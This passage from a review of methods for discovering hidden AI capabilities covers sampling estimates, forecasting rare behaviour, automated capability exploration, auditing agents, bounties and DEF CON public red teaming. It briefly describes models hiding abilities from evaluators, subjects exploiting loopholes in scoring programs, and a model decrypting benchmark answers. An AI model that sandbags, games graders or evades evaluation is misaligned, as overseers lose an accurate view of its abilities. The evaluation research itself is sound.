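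The table shows their results when they accepted only names containing the word "theorem". The last column gives an approximate number of valid answers, calculated from the counts and percentages in their appendix for each model's most common answers. That column also includes related items such as laws and conjectures.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
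| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 536,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 545,000 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 488,000 |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 429,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 17,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 95,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 92,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 570,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 461,000 |

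GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had a higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named appeared only rarely in its answers. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible, since GPT-4o had more training data. Across all their experiments, which also covered diseases, biomedical documents and open-ended writing, they conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. For theorems, however, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total.

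It is hard to believe that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can name only 201 theorems while Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, can name 1,194. Unequal sampling might explain the difference. Li and colleagues state that they queried every model 30,000 times, and in the appendix Gemini's most common theorem appears exactly 30,000 times. But Claude's most common theorem appears only 5,008 times, and the next three appear 4,994 times each, which suggests about 5,000 responses. The disease results are similar, with counts of about 1,086 for Claude where 3,000 queries were planned.

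Unequal sampling can't be the main reason. Mistral-7B gave fewer than a fifth as many valid answers as Claude but named six times as many theorems. DeepSeek-V3 gave more valid answers than any other model but named only 148 theorems. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini repeated nearly the same list in every response, and Claude seems to have done so too. Mistral-7B's answers varied more, although some of the variety was spurious, since its eight most common verified answers included "List of Theorems" and "Theorem".

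A model's estimated total also changed with how the researchers sampled it. The estimate rose when they gave clearer instructions, asked for more theorems at a time, or raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. None of these changes adds a theorem to what the model learned in training, so the estimate seems to measure how many theorems the model would eventually produce with a particular prompt and setting.

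For that narrower purpose, the method works well when it extrapolates only a little. Li and colleagues hid part of their data and used the rest to predict how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched the true numbers when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible one. The published totals, however, extrapolate by a factor of 100. The theory gives little assurance that far out, because its reliable range grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, which is about 13 for the planned 600,000.

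Some of the estimated totals contradict each other. The study's broader definition counts every theorem as a mathematical concept, but the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems and only 203 concepts, and those for Gemini are 515 theorems and 478 concepts. For Mistral-7B, the estimates are 1,723 diseases affecting particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

Li and colleagues chose to look 100 times ahead partly because the estimates stopped rising at around 80. But the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data are. As *t* increases with *k* fixed, the weight on items seen once approaches *k*, and the other weights also approach fixed numbers. So a plateau doesn't show that a model has nearly run out of theorems.

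The choice of *k* can even determine the result. In another experiment, models answered 340 biomedical questions. For each correct answer, the researchers credited the model with every subject keyword attached to the relevant documents. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would have given a share seen of 15% for *k* = 6, 12% for *k* = 8 and 10% for *k* = 10. The published shares are almost the same, at 15% for both models with *k* = 6, 12% for five of the six with *k* = 8 (the other was 14%) and 10% for the one with *k* = 10. The estimate of hidden knowledge was therefore little more than the observed count multiplied by a constant set by *k*.

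### Deciding when to stop testing

A developer may not need to know how many capabilities remain unseen if the chance of meeting a new one is low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for stopping tests when that chance is small. The rule concerns kinds of failure, such as deleting a database or leaking a password, rather than capabilities, but the statistical problem is the same.

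A developer who recalculates the Good–Turing estimate after every test and stops once it looks low will tend to stop when the estimate is too low. The new rule instead keeps an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, designed to stay valid however often the developer checks it.

The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a test revealing a new kind of failure is below some value *u*. Each test multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λ(*u* − *x*), where *x* is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ is now the size of the bet. If the true chance is *u* or higher, the bettor can't expect to make a profit, so a large gain is evidence that the chance is below *u*. The true chance falls as testers find more kinds of failure, so the method keeps opening new bets to prevent early losses from hiding later evidence.

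On records of people using coding agents, the rule gave tighter limits than versions of the Good–Turing estimate, including one valid only for a single check. To use the rule, a developer needs a way to recognise a failure and decide whether it is a new kind. The developer also needs test inputs that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way.

Even a low upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure can allow many such failures when a system is widely used. If the chance is 0.1% per session and the system handles a million sessions a day, about 1,000 sessions a day will contain one. The limit applies only to how often these failures happen, not to how serious they are.

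### Forecasting rare behaviour

Evaluators sometimes worry about a specific behaviour that did not appear in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether such behaviours would appear across far more queries. They mostly tested whether Claude models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects that the models normally refuse to discuss.

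Their method relies on the fact that a query can fail once and succeed on a later attempt. A query's elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. The researchers measured *p* for each test query, even if it was tiny, and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ should fall along a roughly straight line as ψ increases. They fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extended it to estimate the highest *p* in a much larger set.

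A behaviour can be likely to appear across many queries even if it is unlikely on any single one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

When they used 900 queries to predict the highest *p* among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the few with the highest *p*.

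These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier than judging whole responses. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere, although a response can contain the right keyword and still be useless. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the most effective query would work more than half the time.

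Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. They point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The method can forecast rare successes at a known task, but because someone must name the behaviour first, it can't reveal an ability nobody has thought to test.

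### What sampling cannot reach

All these methods estimate what would happen if evaluators kept sampling in the same way. In the Good–Turing calculation, *p* is the chance that a probe brings out a given ability and the evaluators record it. An ability with a *p* of zero adds nothing to *n*₁ or to the estimated chance of seeing something new, so the estimate can fall to zero while the model still has abilities that nobody has seen.

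This applies to untried, under-elicited and unrecognised abilities. A model that is only asked to diagnose disease from X-rays will never report a patient's race, however many X-rays the evaluators use. A language model that plays chess well from a game record may never do so in a test that describes the board in words. If a model stated a true theorem that no mathematician had published, KnowSum's verification step would discard it as made up.

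*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports that three small language models seemed to know some answers they never gave, even when sampled repeatedly. The researchers asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one the model had given.

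More sampling would not have helped much. For the questions about authors, the last 200 of 1,000 answers from one model added only 0.003 to the total probability covered by its answers. A Good–Turing estimate would probably have indicated that little remained to be found, which would have been correct for the answers the model was likely to give next.

The classifier's ranking doesn't prove that the model could have used the missing answer. Recognising a correct name is easier than recalling it, and the researchers had to add the name to the list themselves. The gap also varied widely between models. On a broader measure of how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones, the classifier beat the best method based on output probabilities by 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama.

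A low estimate is harder to interpret when a system surpasses its evaluators. There may be few new abilities left to find, or only few that the evaluators can think to ask for and recognise, and the counts look the same in both cases. A high estimate is more informative, because it shows that evaluators could find more abilities even with the current prompts.

Evaluators can check a low estimate by trying a second, independently designed set of prompts. If the first set suggests that only 1% of further prompts would reveal something new, but 30% of those in the second set do, then the first set covered too little. Automated exploration and large numbers of users can both supply different prompts, but any estimate based on them again applies only to the prompts they tend to produce.

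## Automated exploration by AI models

Language models can write test tasks much faster than people can, and can also attempt them and grade the answers. A developer could therefore leave one model to explore another's abilities for days, without anyone deciding in advance which abilities to look for. The results depend on which tasks the exploring model writes and whether the grades are right.

### How Automated Capability Discovery works

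Lu, Hu and Clune describe their own such system, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). One model, called the scientist, proposes tasks for another, called the subject. The same model can fill both roles.

ACD borrows from research on open-ended processes, such as evolution, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal. It keeps an archive of tasks, beginning with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. In each round, the scientist sees some of the earlier tasks and proposes something different.

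A proposal is a short Python program containing two tasks that test the same ability, instructions for the subject, and a scoring rule. If a task has a single right answer, the program can check it. For more open tasks, such as writing a story, the program sends the answer to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which decides whether it passes. The scientist sees how the subject did and can revise the proposal up to five times, correcting errors or changing the difficulty. The subject reasons step by step before answering, and ACD counts the ability as present if the subject succeeds in at least three of five attempts.

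A novelty filter determines which tasks enter the archive. It converts a description of the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the five nearest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o then judges whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with those five. GPT-4o had this role in every experiment, even when a different model was the scientist.

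The scientist could use only standard Python software, and Lu and colleagues told it not to download data or open files. All the tasks were single exchanges in text. These restrictions make the system safer to run, but they also prevent it from finding many abilities. A scientist that thought to ask whether a model could identify race from an X-ray would have had no X-rays to show it and no patient records to check its answers against. A single exchange also could not have revealed the long series of steps that Claude Opus 4.6 took to decrypt the BrowseComp answers.

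### What GPT-4o found in itself

In the main experiment, GPT-4o explored its own abilities for 5,000 rounds. The filter kept 1,330 tasks, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups. The experiment cost $450, or about 9 cents per proposal and 34 cents per task kept.

By ACD's scoring, GPT-4o's success rate was 100% for legal texts, recipes, dialogue and metaphors, 70% for puzzles, and 55% for advanced mathematics. The perfect scores came in areas where answers are hard to check by program, so GPT-4o was probably grading much of its own prose.

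About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that ACD had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. Like a Good–Turing estimate, the figure indicates only how much this scientist model would probably add if it continued. A scientist model could keep the rate high indefinitely by putting familiar tasks in unusual settings.

All 25 groups are kinds of ability that people already knew language models had, including programming, poetry, music notation, game design and historical analysis. ACD found many new variants of these tasks, some of which GPT-4o unexpectedly failed, but it is hard to point to a discovery comparable to a model learning chess from game records or a video generator solving mazes.

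A "discovery" may be new only to the model that makes it. When GPT-4o explored Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, it found that Llama sometimes repeated itself endlessly while working on a logic puzzle. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people already knew smaller models did this, but they call it a genuine discovery for GPT-4o because its training data ended in October 2023, before the Llama model came out. This shows that a model can learn about another model it has never encountered, but it doesn't show that it can find something that would surprise the other model's developers.

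ACD's summary of its results could also hide an unfamiliar ability. The clustering program required at least 16 tasks to form a group, so an ability that appeared in only two or three of the 1,330 tasks would not get its own group. Someone would have to notice it among the individual results.

### Who decides what is surprising

Lu and colleagues tried to automate the search for surprises but ended up choosing the examples themselves. They first asked crowd workers to mark the tasks they found surprising, which turned out to be about 37% of them, far too many to be useful. They also asked the model to predict which results people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that surprised the researchers.

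Several of the paper's examples are weaker than they appear. The paper praises GPT-4o for solving a novel 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbours. The riddle printed in the appendix has 15 clues, and they are almost word for word those of the well-known zebra puzzle that *Life International* published in 1962. If this is the riddle the paper refers to, GPT-4o could have remembered the answer.

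Another example credits GPT-4o with surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task describes an object from the front, side and top, and asks for its three-dimensional shape. Read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object fits both. On a looser reading, the object is a low box with a pyramid on top, like a simple house. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid, giving its height as three units in one sentence and five in another, and ACD counted the answer as a success.

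One of the supposed failures may be a correct answer. The task was to reverse the words of a sentence ending in "dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o left "Dog" in its answer. But the second step had already capitalised the word, so a program that followed the instructions literally would find no "dog" to replace and would give the same answer. A person would probably have wanted "Cat", but the result is at least ambiguous.

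In three examples from an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the printed answer doesn't match the question. A question about the invented language Lojban has an answer about Ithkuil, a different invented language. A question about an echolocating species called the Resonants has an answer about a species called the Chromavores. In the third, GPT-4o was supposed to build a cipher from ten colour words but used ten animals.

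Each proposal contained two tasks, so the paper may have printed one task's question with the other's answer. In the cipher example, GPT-4o encoded every letter of the message correctly using the animal key. If the second task asked for animals, the paper presents a correct answer as a failure to follow instructions. The paper presents the two language examples as successes, and its main text gives a different answer for the Resonants that does fit the question. Both facts also suggest a mix-up.

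In at least one of the examples, GPT-4o made a clear and interesting mistake. It started with 5, added 3, multiplied by 2, subtracted 4 and got 10 instead of 12. But if several of the few examples that researchers picked by hand have problems, the many that nobody examined probably have them too.

### How reliable the scoring was

Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the tasks and answers from GPT-4o's exploration of itself. The workers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these verdicts with ACD's automatic scores.

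| | Raters thought the answer correct | Raters thought it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ACD scored it correct | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| ACD scored it wrong | 6.4% | 4.5% |

The researchers summarise the agreement between ACD and the raters with an F1 score of 0.86, which the paper describes as quite high. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision, the share of answers ACD passed that raters also thought correct, was 81% (72.2/89.2). Recall, the share of answers raters thought correct that ACD also passed, was 92% (72.2/78.6).

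A scorer that passed every answer would have done better than ACD. Raters thought 79% of the answers were correct, so its precision would have been 79%, its recall 100% and its F1 score 0.88. It would have agreed with the raters on about 79% of answers, compared with 77% for ACD. If ACD and the raters had passed answers independently of each other, at their actual overall rates, they would still have agreed about 72% of the time.

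The F1 score hides this because it leaves out the answers that both ACD and the raters called wrong, so it rewards a lenient scorer when most answers are right. The wrong answers matter more for finding out what a model can't do. Raters thought 21.5% of the answers were wrong, and ACD caught only about a fifth of those (4.5% of all answers). Its reported failures were also unreliable, since raters thought 59% of the answers it marked wrong were correct.

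Lu and colleagues report that ACD's automatic scores agreed less with raters on tasks the raters considered very difficult, which is where an explorer most needs reliable scoring. The raters' judgments showed GPT-4o's success rate dropping steeply as tasks became harder, while ACD's scores hardly changed. Someone who relied on the automatic scores could conclude that GPT-4o handled difficult tasks about as well as easy ones.

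Some of the disagreements may also be the raters' mistakes. They were not specialists, and someone who can't follow a proof may reject a correct one or accept a bad one. If the raters were wrong, ACD's scoring was better than these figures suggest. But the survey then can't confirm that the scoring is good, especially on hard tasks, because the raters' judgments are its only standard of correctness.

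Faults in a task can also look like failures of the subject. If the scoring program crashes, ACD records a score of zero. The scientist is warned that an earlier failure may mean either that the subject could not solve the task or that the task was faulty. The subject also had no tools and at most 1,000 tokens for each response, including its reasoning, so it may have failed some tasks that it could have solved with tools or more tokens.

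Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scoring is biased towards passing answers, and they recommend using ACD to supplement existing tests. That recommendation seems right, because ACD is a cheap way to generate tasks for people to look at, but on this evidence its scores are not reliable enough to be used to judge what a model can do.

### The explorer shapes the results

ACD ran for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models.

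| Scientist | Subject | New tasks | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing the subject (the model being tested) with a much weaker model changed the results less than replacing the scientist (the model proposing the tasks). GPT-4o proposed similar kinds of tasks for Llama and for itself, although Llama passed far fewer of the puzzles. With Claude as the scientist, the number of new tasks more than doubled, and the tasks became more abstract. Only one full run of each pair is available, but the difference is large.

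Lu and colleagues also ran three shorter explorations of GPT-4o with different random starting points and found a similar range of tasks each time. They suggest that ACD can produce a stable "capability signature" for a model. But GPT-4o was both scientist and subject in these runs, so the consistency could just as easily come from the kinds of tasks it tends to generate as scientist. The comparison in the table suggests that much of the consistency does come from this tendency.

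Claude's larger number of tasks doesn't necessarily mean that it discovered more abilities. Nine of its 46 groups have "quantum" in the name, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling, and these nine contain about 22% of its tasks. Writing a quantum-inspired story may require much the same ability as writing any other story. GPT-4o, which judged novelty, may also have overrated the novelty of Claude's unusual combinations of subjects. Lu and colleagues had told the scientist not to combine too many concepts in one task, but Claude seems to have done so regularly.

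The groups are based on how similar the task descriptions are, and tasks with different descriptions can need the same ability. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) point out in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* that sorting questions by topic or embedding often fails to capture the abilities they share. For example, adjusting a recipe for twelve guests and scaling up a chemical mixture for a factory would look quite different, even though both depend on the same arithmetic. The number of groups, whether 25 or 46, is therefore not a count of abilities.

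*Generalizable Capability Evaluation* defines a capability relative to a chosen family of tasks, and treats an evaluation as an attempt to infer performance on the whole family from a limited number of questions. People choose the family in an ordinary benchmark, whereas in ACD it is roughly the set of tasks that the scientist model would propose and the filter would accept. Running more rounds can give a fuller description of that set, but little information about tasks the scientist would never propose.

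Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several different models as scientists. This would help most if the models had different blind spots. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share some blind spots, and the experiments don't measure the overlap.

### Covering a subject systematically

An explorer can also start from a subject area and try to cover all of it. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) presents ACE, a method that uses a powerful language model to break a field into capabilities and write tasks for each. For mathematics, it produced 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks.

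Covering a field in this detail makes testing expensive, so ACE tests a model on only some of the capabilities and estimates the rest. It represents each capability as a point in a space where similar capabilities are close together, and fits a statistical model of how performance varies across that space. It chooses each new test according to what the earlier ones left uncertain, a method called active learning. When ACE had tested fewer than half of the capabilities, its estimates had a root mean square error of at most 0.01 compared with testing all of them.

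ACE's capabilities included 94% of the mathematical skills defined on Wikipedia, along with some new ones. This is better evidence of coverage than ACD offers, because Wikipedia's list comes from outside the system. An evaluator who would have tested only algebra and geometry could use ACE to find neglected areas with little effort.

But Wikipedia's list contains only skills that people have already described, so matching it doesn't show how well ACE would find undescribed ones. The saving also comes from assuming that a model performs similarly on similar capabilities. That is usually reasonable, and the small error suggests that it worked for these 433 capabilities, but hidden abilities are often exceptions. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played strong chess from a game record while chat models seemed unable to play. If ACE had tested only similar capabilities, it could have given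 a confident but wrong estimate of the exception.

### Tasks that a computer can check

ACD's scoring problems come largely from tasks that have no checkable answer. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoids this by having language models set each other tasks that a computer can score. In the paper's experiments, every task was to predict the output of a short program. SKATE runs the program in an isolated environment to find the right answer, so no model has to judge the responses.

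In each of SKATE's 50 rounds, every model writes one question and nine wrong answers to it, and all the models answer the question, including the one that wrote it. The other models see the correct answer with three of the wrong ones, several times, until the estimate of how often they answer correctly is stable. The order of the options varies because it can affect a model's choice.

The instructions encourage each model to write questions that it can answer but its opponents can't. SKATE rejects any question too similar to one the same model has already asked, so a model can't win by repeatedly exploiting a single weakness. It then ranks the models using TrueSkill, a system for competitive games that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is.

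In one set of experiments, four models played under five settings that varied what they could see of earlier rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always came first, and Anthropic's smaller Claude 3 Haiku always came last. Showing the models more of the game's history sometimes led them to adjust the difficulty of their questions, but it barely affected the ranking. Gould and colleagues conclude that the models could make only limited use of this history and did not yet plan strategically against their opponents.

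In a larger tournament with six models, weaker models could consistently rank stronger ones. Models could also write questions that favoured their own strengths. This would bias a neutral exam, but it is useful for exploration because it gives models an incentive to show what they are good at.

A weaker model can test a stronger one because writing a program is often easier than predicting its output. Almost any model can write a program that shuffles a list of numbers a thousand times according to a complicated rule. The model that wrote the program may be unable to predict the final list, but running the program produces it, and predictions from a model of any ability can be checked against the result.

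Gould and colleagues argue that many other tasks can take this form, including counting the letters in a word, solving mathematical problems and playing chess. They also mention tasks whose answers are hard to produce but easy to verify, such as proving theorems in a formal language. A model could propose a theorem without knowing how to prove it, and a proof checker could confirm a proof that neither the model nor its developers understood.

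SKATE would tend to overlook an ability that all the models share, because its most valuable questions distinguish one model from the others. Its multiple-choice format excludes open-ended work. Predicting a program's output can involve many kinds of reasoning, but it would not reveal that a model was unusually persuasive, or that it could recognise something in a photograph that people can't see.

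### Searching for behaviour instead of ability

Other automated methods search for harmful behaviour. In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts designed to make another do something it shouldn't. Gould and colleagues say this research focuses on jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safety training, and not on exploring the limits of what a model can do.

Auditing agents carry out longer investigations. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool of this type, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to explore, and an auditing model then interacts with the target model over many turns, playing the user and simulating the target model's tools. Another model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception or flattery.

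This helps with a different problem from the one ACD addresses. An audit for deception starts from a known behaviour and searches for the circumstances that bring it out. It can succeed without discovering any new ability in the target, since every capable language model can write a false sentence.

Long transcripts could still reveal an unexpected ability by accident, as they did with BrowseComp, but simulated tools make this harder. If the target writes an attack on a simulated computer, the auditing model has to make up what happens next, so an apparent success doesn't show that the attack would work. Confirming the ability would require a real computer in an isolated environment.

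### When the explorer is weaker than its subject

Developers will often want to explore a new model that is more capable than any available scientist model. The ACD experiments provide little evidence about this case, because GPT-4o explored itself and a weaker model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explored GPT-4o, which was broadly comparable to it. A developer could use the new model to explore itself, but it would be grading its own work, and a model hiding an ability could avoid proposing tasks that revealed it.

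Like a human evaluator, a weaker scientist can propose tasks that it can't do, though it may be less likely to come up with them. ACD could make this worse because it prompts the scientist to adjust the difficulty after seeing the subject's results, and a scientist that wrongly judges a hard task to be solved has no reason to revise it.

Recognising success is the more serious difficulty. ACD passed 92% of the answers that raters thought correct and 79% of those they thought wrong. If a scientist proposed 10,000 unusual tasks and the subject could do 100 of them, ACD would report about 92 real abilities and about 7,800 false ones at these rates, so only about one report in 86 would be real. People would have to check thousands of reports to find the real abilities, and ACD's performance on hard tasks suggests that its error rates could be even higher.

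A reliable check greatly changes this result. If a program wrongly passed only 1% of failed attempts, there would be about 99 false reports, and nearly half of the reported abilities would be real, even if the scientist were no more capable. Outcome tests gave the same advantage to researchers who could not see race in an X-ray, but an automated explorer can use such tests thousands of times a day.

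A scientist model that writes its own scoring program may leave a loophole that lets the subject model pass without doing the task. ACD instructs the scientist to look for such loopholes, but a weaker scientist will probably miss some that a stronger subject finds. The score then doesn't accurately measure the intended ability, though the transcript may reveal a different one that nobody was testing for.

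The models in these experiments date mostly from 2024, and Lu and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to be much more effective explorers. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with AC/DC, a system that produces new models from existing ones while it produces new tasks. The models it collects cover a wider range of tasks over time. AC/DC can therefore find abilities that a model would have after further modification, which an explorer that only writes prompts would miss.

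A more capable scientist model should propose more tasks and make fewer grading mistakes, but the subject models will be more capable too. When a task has a reliable check, the capability gap between scientist and subject mainly affects which tasks the scientist proposes. Legal advice, persuasion and long-term plans have no such check, so the scientist or a person has to judge the results. A weak judge may pass nearly everything, as GPT-4o often did when it graded its own answers.

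## Crowds, bounties and free exploration by people

Amodei was speaking loosely when he said that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to learn what it can do, but simple arithmetic supports him. If each prompt has a probability *p* of revealing an ability, the chance that at least one of *N* prompts reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose one prompt in a million reveals a given ability. An evaluator with 1,000 test prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and one with 100,000 has a chance of about 10%. With a million prompts the chance is 63%, and with three million it is 95%. Few test teams can write that many prompts, but the users of a popular chatbot send far more.

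The formula assumes that prompts are independent, but people copy each other and ask about the same things. If the million prompts contain only 10,000 different ideas, each tried by 100 people, and the repeats reveal nothing new, the chance of finding the ability falls to 1%.

A crowd can also have a shared blind spot. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be two in a million, because the ability concerns something this crowd asks about, or zero, because it doesn't. The average is still one in a million, but a million prompts now have a 43% chance of revealing the ability, and no number of prompts can raise this above 50%. Adding more people with the same interests won't raise that limit, though adding people with different interests might.

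Someone also has to notice the ability and report it. A user who gets a startling answer may take it for a lucky guess or a mistake. If only one in a hundred people who come across the ability does both, a million prompts have about a 1% chance of producing a report. Organisers of crowd projects try to improve these odds by choosing whom to ask and what to reward.

### BIG-bench

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) is a 2022 collection of language-model tests by researchers at Google, OpenAI and many other organisations. Kearns reports 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Anyone could submit a task, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and reviewers judged submissions by ten criteria. The open invitation brought in tasks in languages other than English. Human experts also checked that the problems made sense and provided scores for comparison.

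In one task, a model had to identify a film from a row of emojis. Quanta Magazine (2023) reports that the simplest models produced nonsense, models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Ethan Dyer, a Google researcher who helped organise the project, told the magazine, "Despite trying to expect surprises, I'm surprised at the things these models can do."

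It is less clear whether any task revealed an ability that its own author did not expect. Whoever wrote the emoji task had already imagined a model solving it and had to supply the right answers. The surprise was that a model succeeded so soon. To measure how often task authors were surprised, the organisers would have needed a forecast from each author before any model attempted the task. Dyer's remark is much weaker evidence.

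The BIG-bench results support collecting tasks widely. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) describes how performance improved steadily with model size on most tasks but jumped suddenly on others. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues classified 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and found no clear trend in which types of task showed such a jump. They could have missed a real pattern, because most subject labels covered fewer than twenty tasks, but an evaluator with their data could not have used a task's subject to predict whether performance would jump.

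Researchers later selected a smaller set, BIG-Bench Hard, which also became popular. Kearns explains that they kept 23 tasks that were easy to score by exact match or multiple choice and on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. This is a sensible way to find out what models still can't do, but it removes the tasks on which a model had already done unexpectedly well, along with open-ended tasks that might have shown something new.

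### Paying people to find confident mistakes

A bounty is a payment for each finding that meets a stated standard. An early experiment with bounties, from before modern language models, measured how much a paid crowd adds to ordinary testing, though it looked for errors rather than abilities. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied two programs that helped advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech or adult content. The researchers wanted to find offensive pages that the programs confidently classified as harmless.

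Such pages are very hard to find by chance. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the program classifies 95% of pages correctly, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the program missed. Testers therefore usually sample equal numbers of pages from each level of the program's confidence. This finds more errors, but mostly in cases where the program's confidence was low.

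The researchers paid online workers one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the program. Other people then checked the submissions.

| Program | Errors among pages sampled by confidence | Errors among pages the workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been completely confident that the page was harmless. A new model trained on the workers' discoveries could learn patterns in them, which suggests they were not just isolated oddities. But those patterns were of little use for predicting the errors found by sampling, so the two methods seem to have found different weaknesses.

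The table may overstate the crowd's efficiency, because Attenberg and colleagues report errors per submission, not per hour or dollar. A worker might search the web for some time and see how the program classifies several pages before submitting one, while a reviewer only has to read the page that the sample supplies. The stronger result is that people found errors the program made with high confidence, which the usual method rarely found.

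The researchers needed several attempts to get the payments right. At first, workers waited a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. After the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had misclassified as offensive, because these were much easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the program was wrong. The researchers then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and made the bonus larger when the program had been more confident.

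The last change suggests how a bounty for hidden abilities could work. A developer could publish forecasts of what a new model can't do and pay the most for a demonstration that contradicts a confident forecast. This would reward surprising discoveries without anyone having to list them in advance. The developer would still need a way to confirm each demonstration. This was easy for Attenberg and colleagues because people could read a page and agree on whether it was offensive.

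*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a later method that combines human workers with an algorithm. The algorithm derives simple rules that approximate how a program reaches its confident predictions, and the workers try to find cases where a rule gives the wrong answer. The rules help workers find promising places to look, but only within the program's existing task.

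### Public red teaming

Red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures and harmful abilities, was mostly private until August 2023, when the hacker conference DEF CON opened it to the public. The White House account *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes the event as the first public assessment of this kind. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days and held 17,469 conversations with language models. They submitted 6,384 of these as successes, and judges accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or 42%.

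This was a huge event for red teaming but small compared with ordinary use. The organisers counted 164,208 messages, including the models' replies, so people wrote roughly 82,000. If they divided these evenly among the eight models, each model received about 10,000. That would give about a 1% chance, per model, of revealing an ability that one prompt in a million brings out.

The event also had a narrower aim than free exploration. Participants chose from 21 challenges the organisers had written beforehand, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic mistake or invent a law. The public broadcaster KQED describes a game board that offered 20 points for false claims about a political figure and 50 for bias against a group. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. A participant who discovered a remarkable but harmless capability would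 have earned no points for it.

The crowd also spread its effort unevenly, with the five most popular challenges accounting for 44% of conversations. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, while one about harmful behaviour in languages other than English attracted 414. The most open challenge asked for a harmful response using a technique not on the organisers' list. It attracted 678 conversations, about 4% of the total, and even there people were looking for new ways to produce a familiar kind of result.

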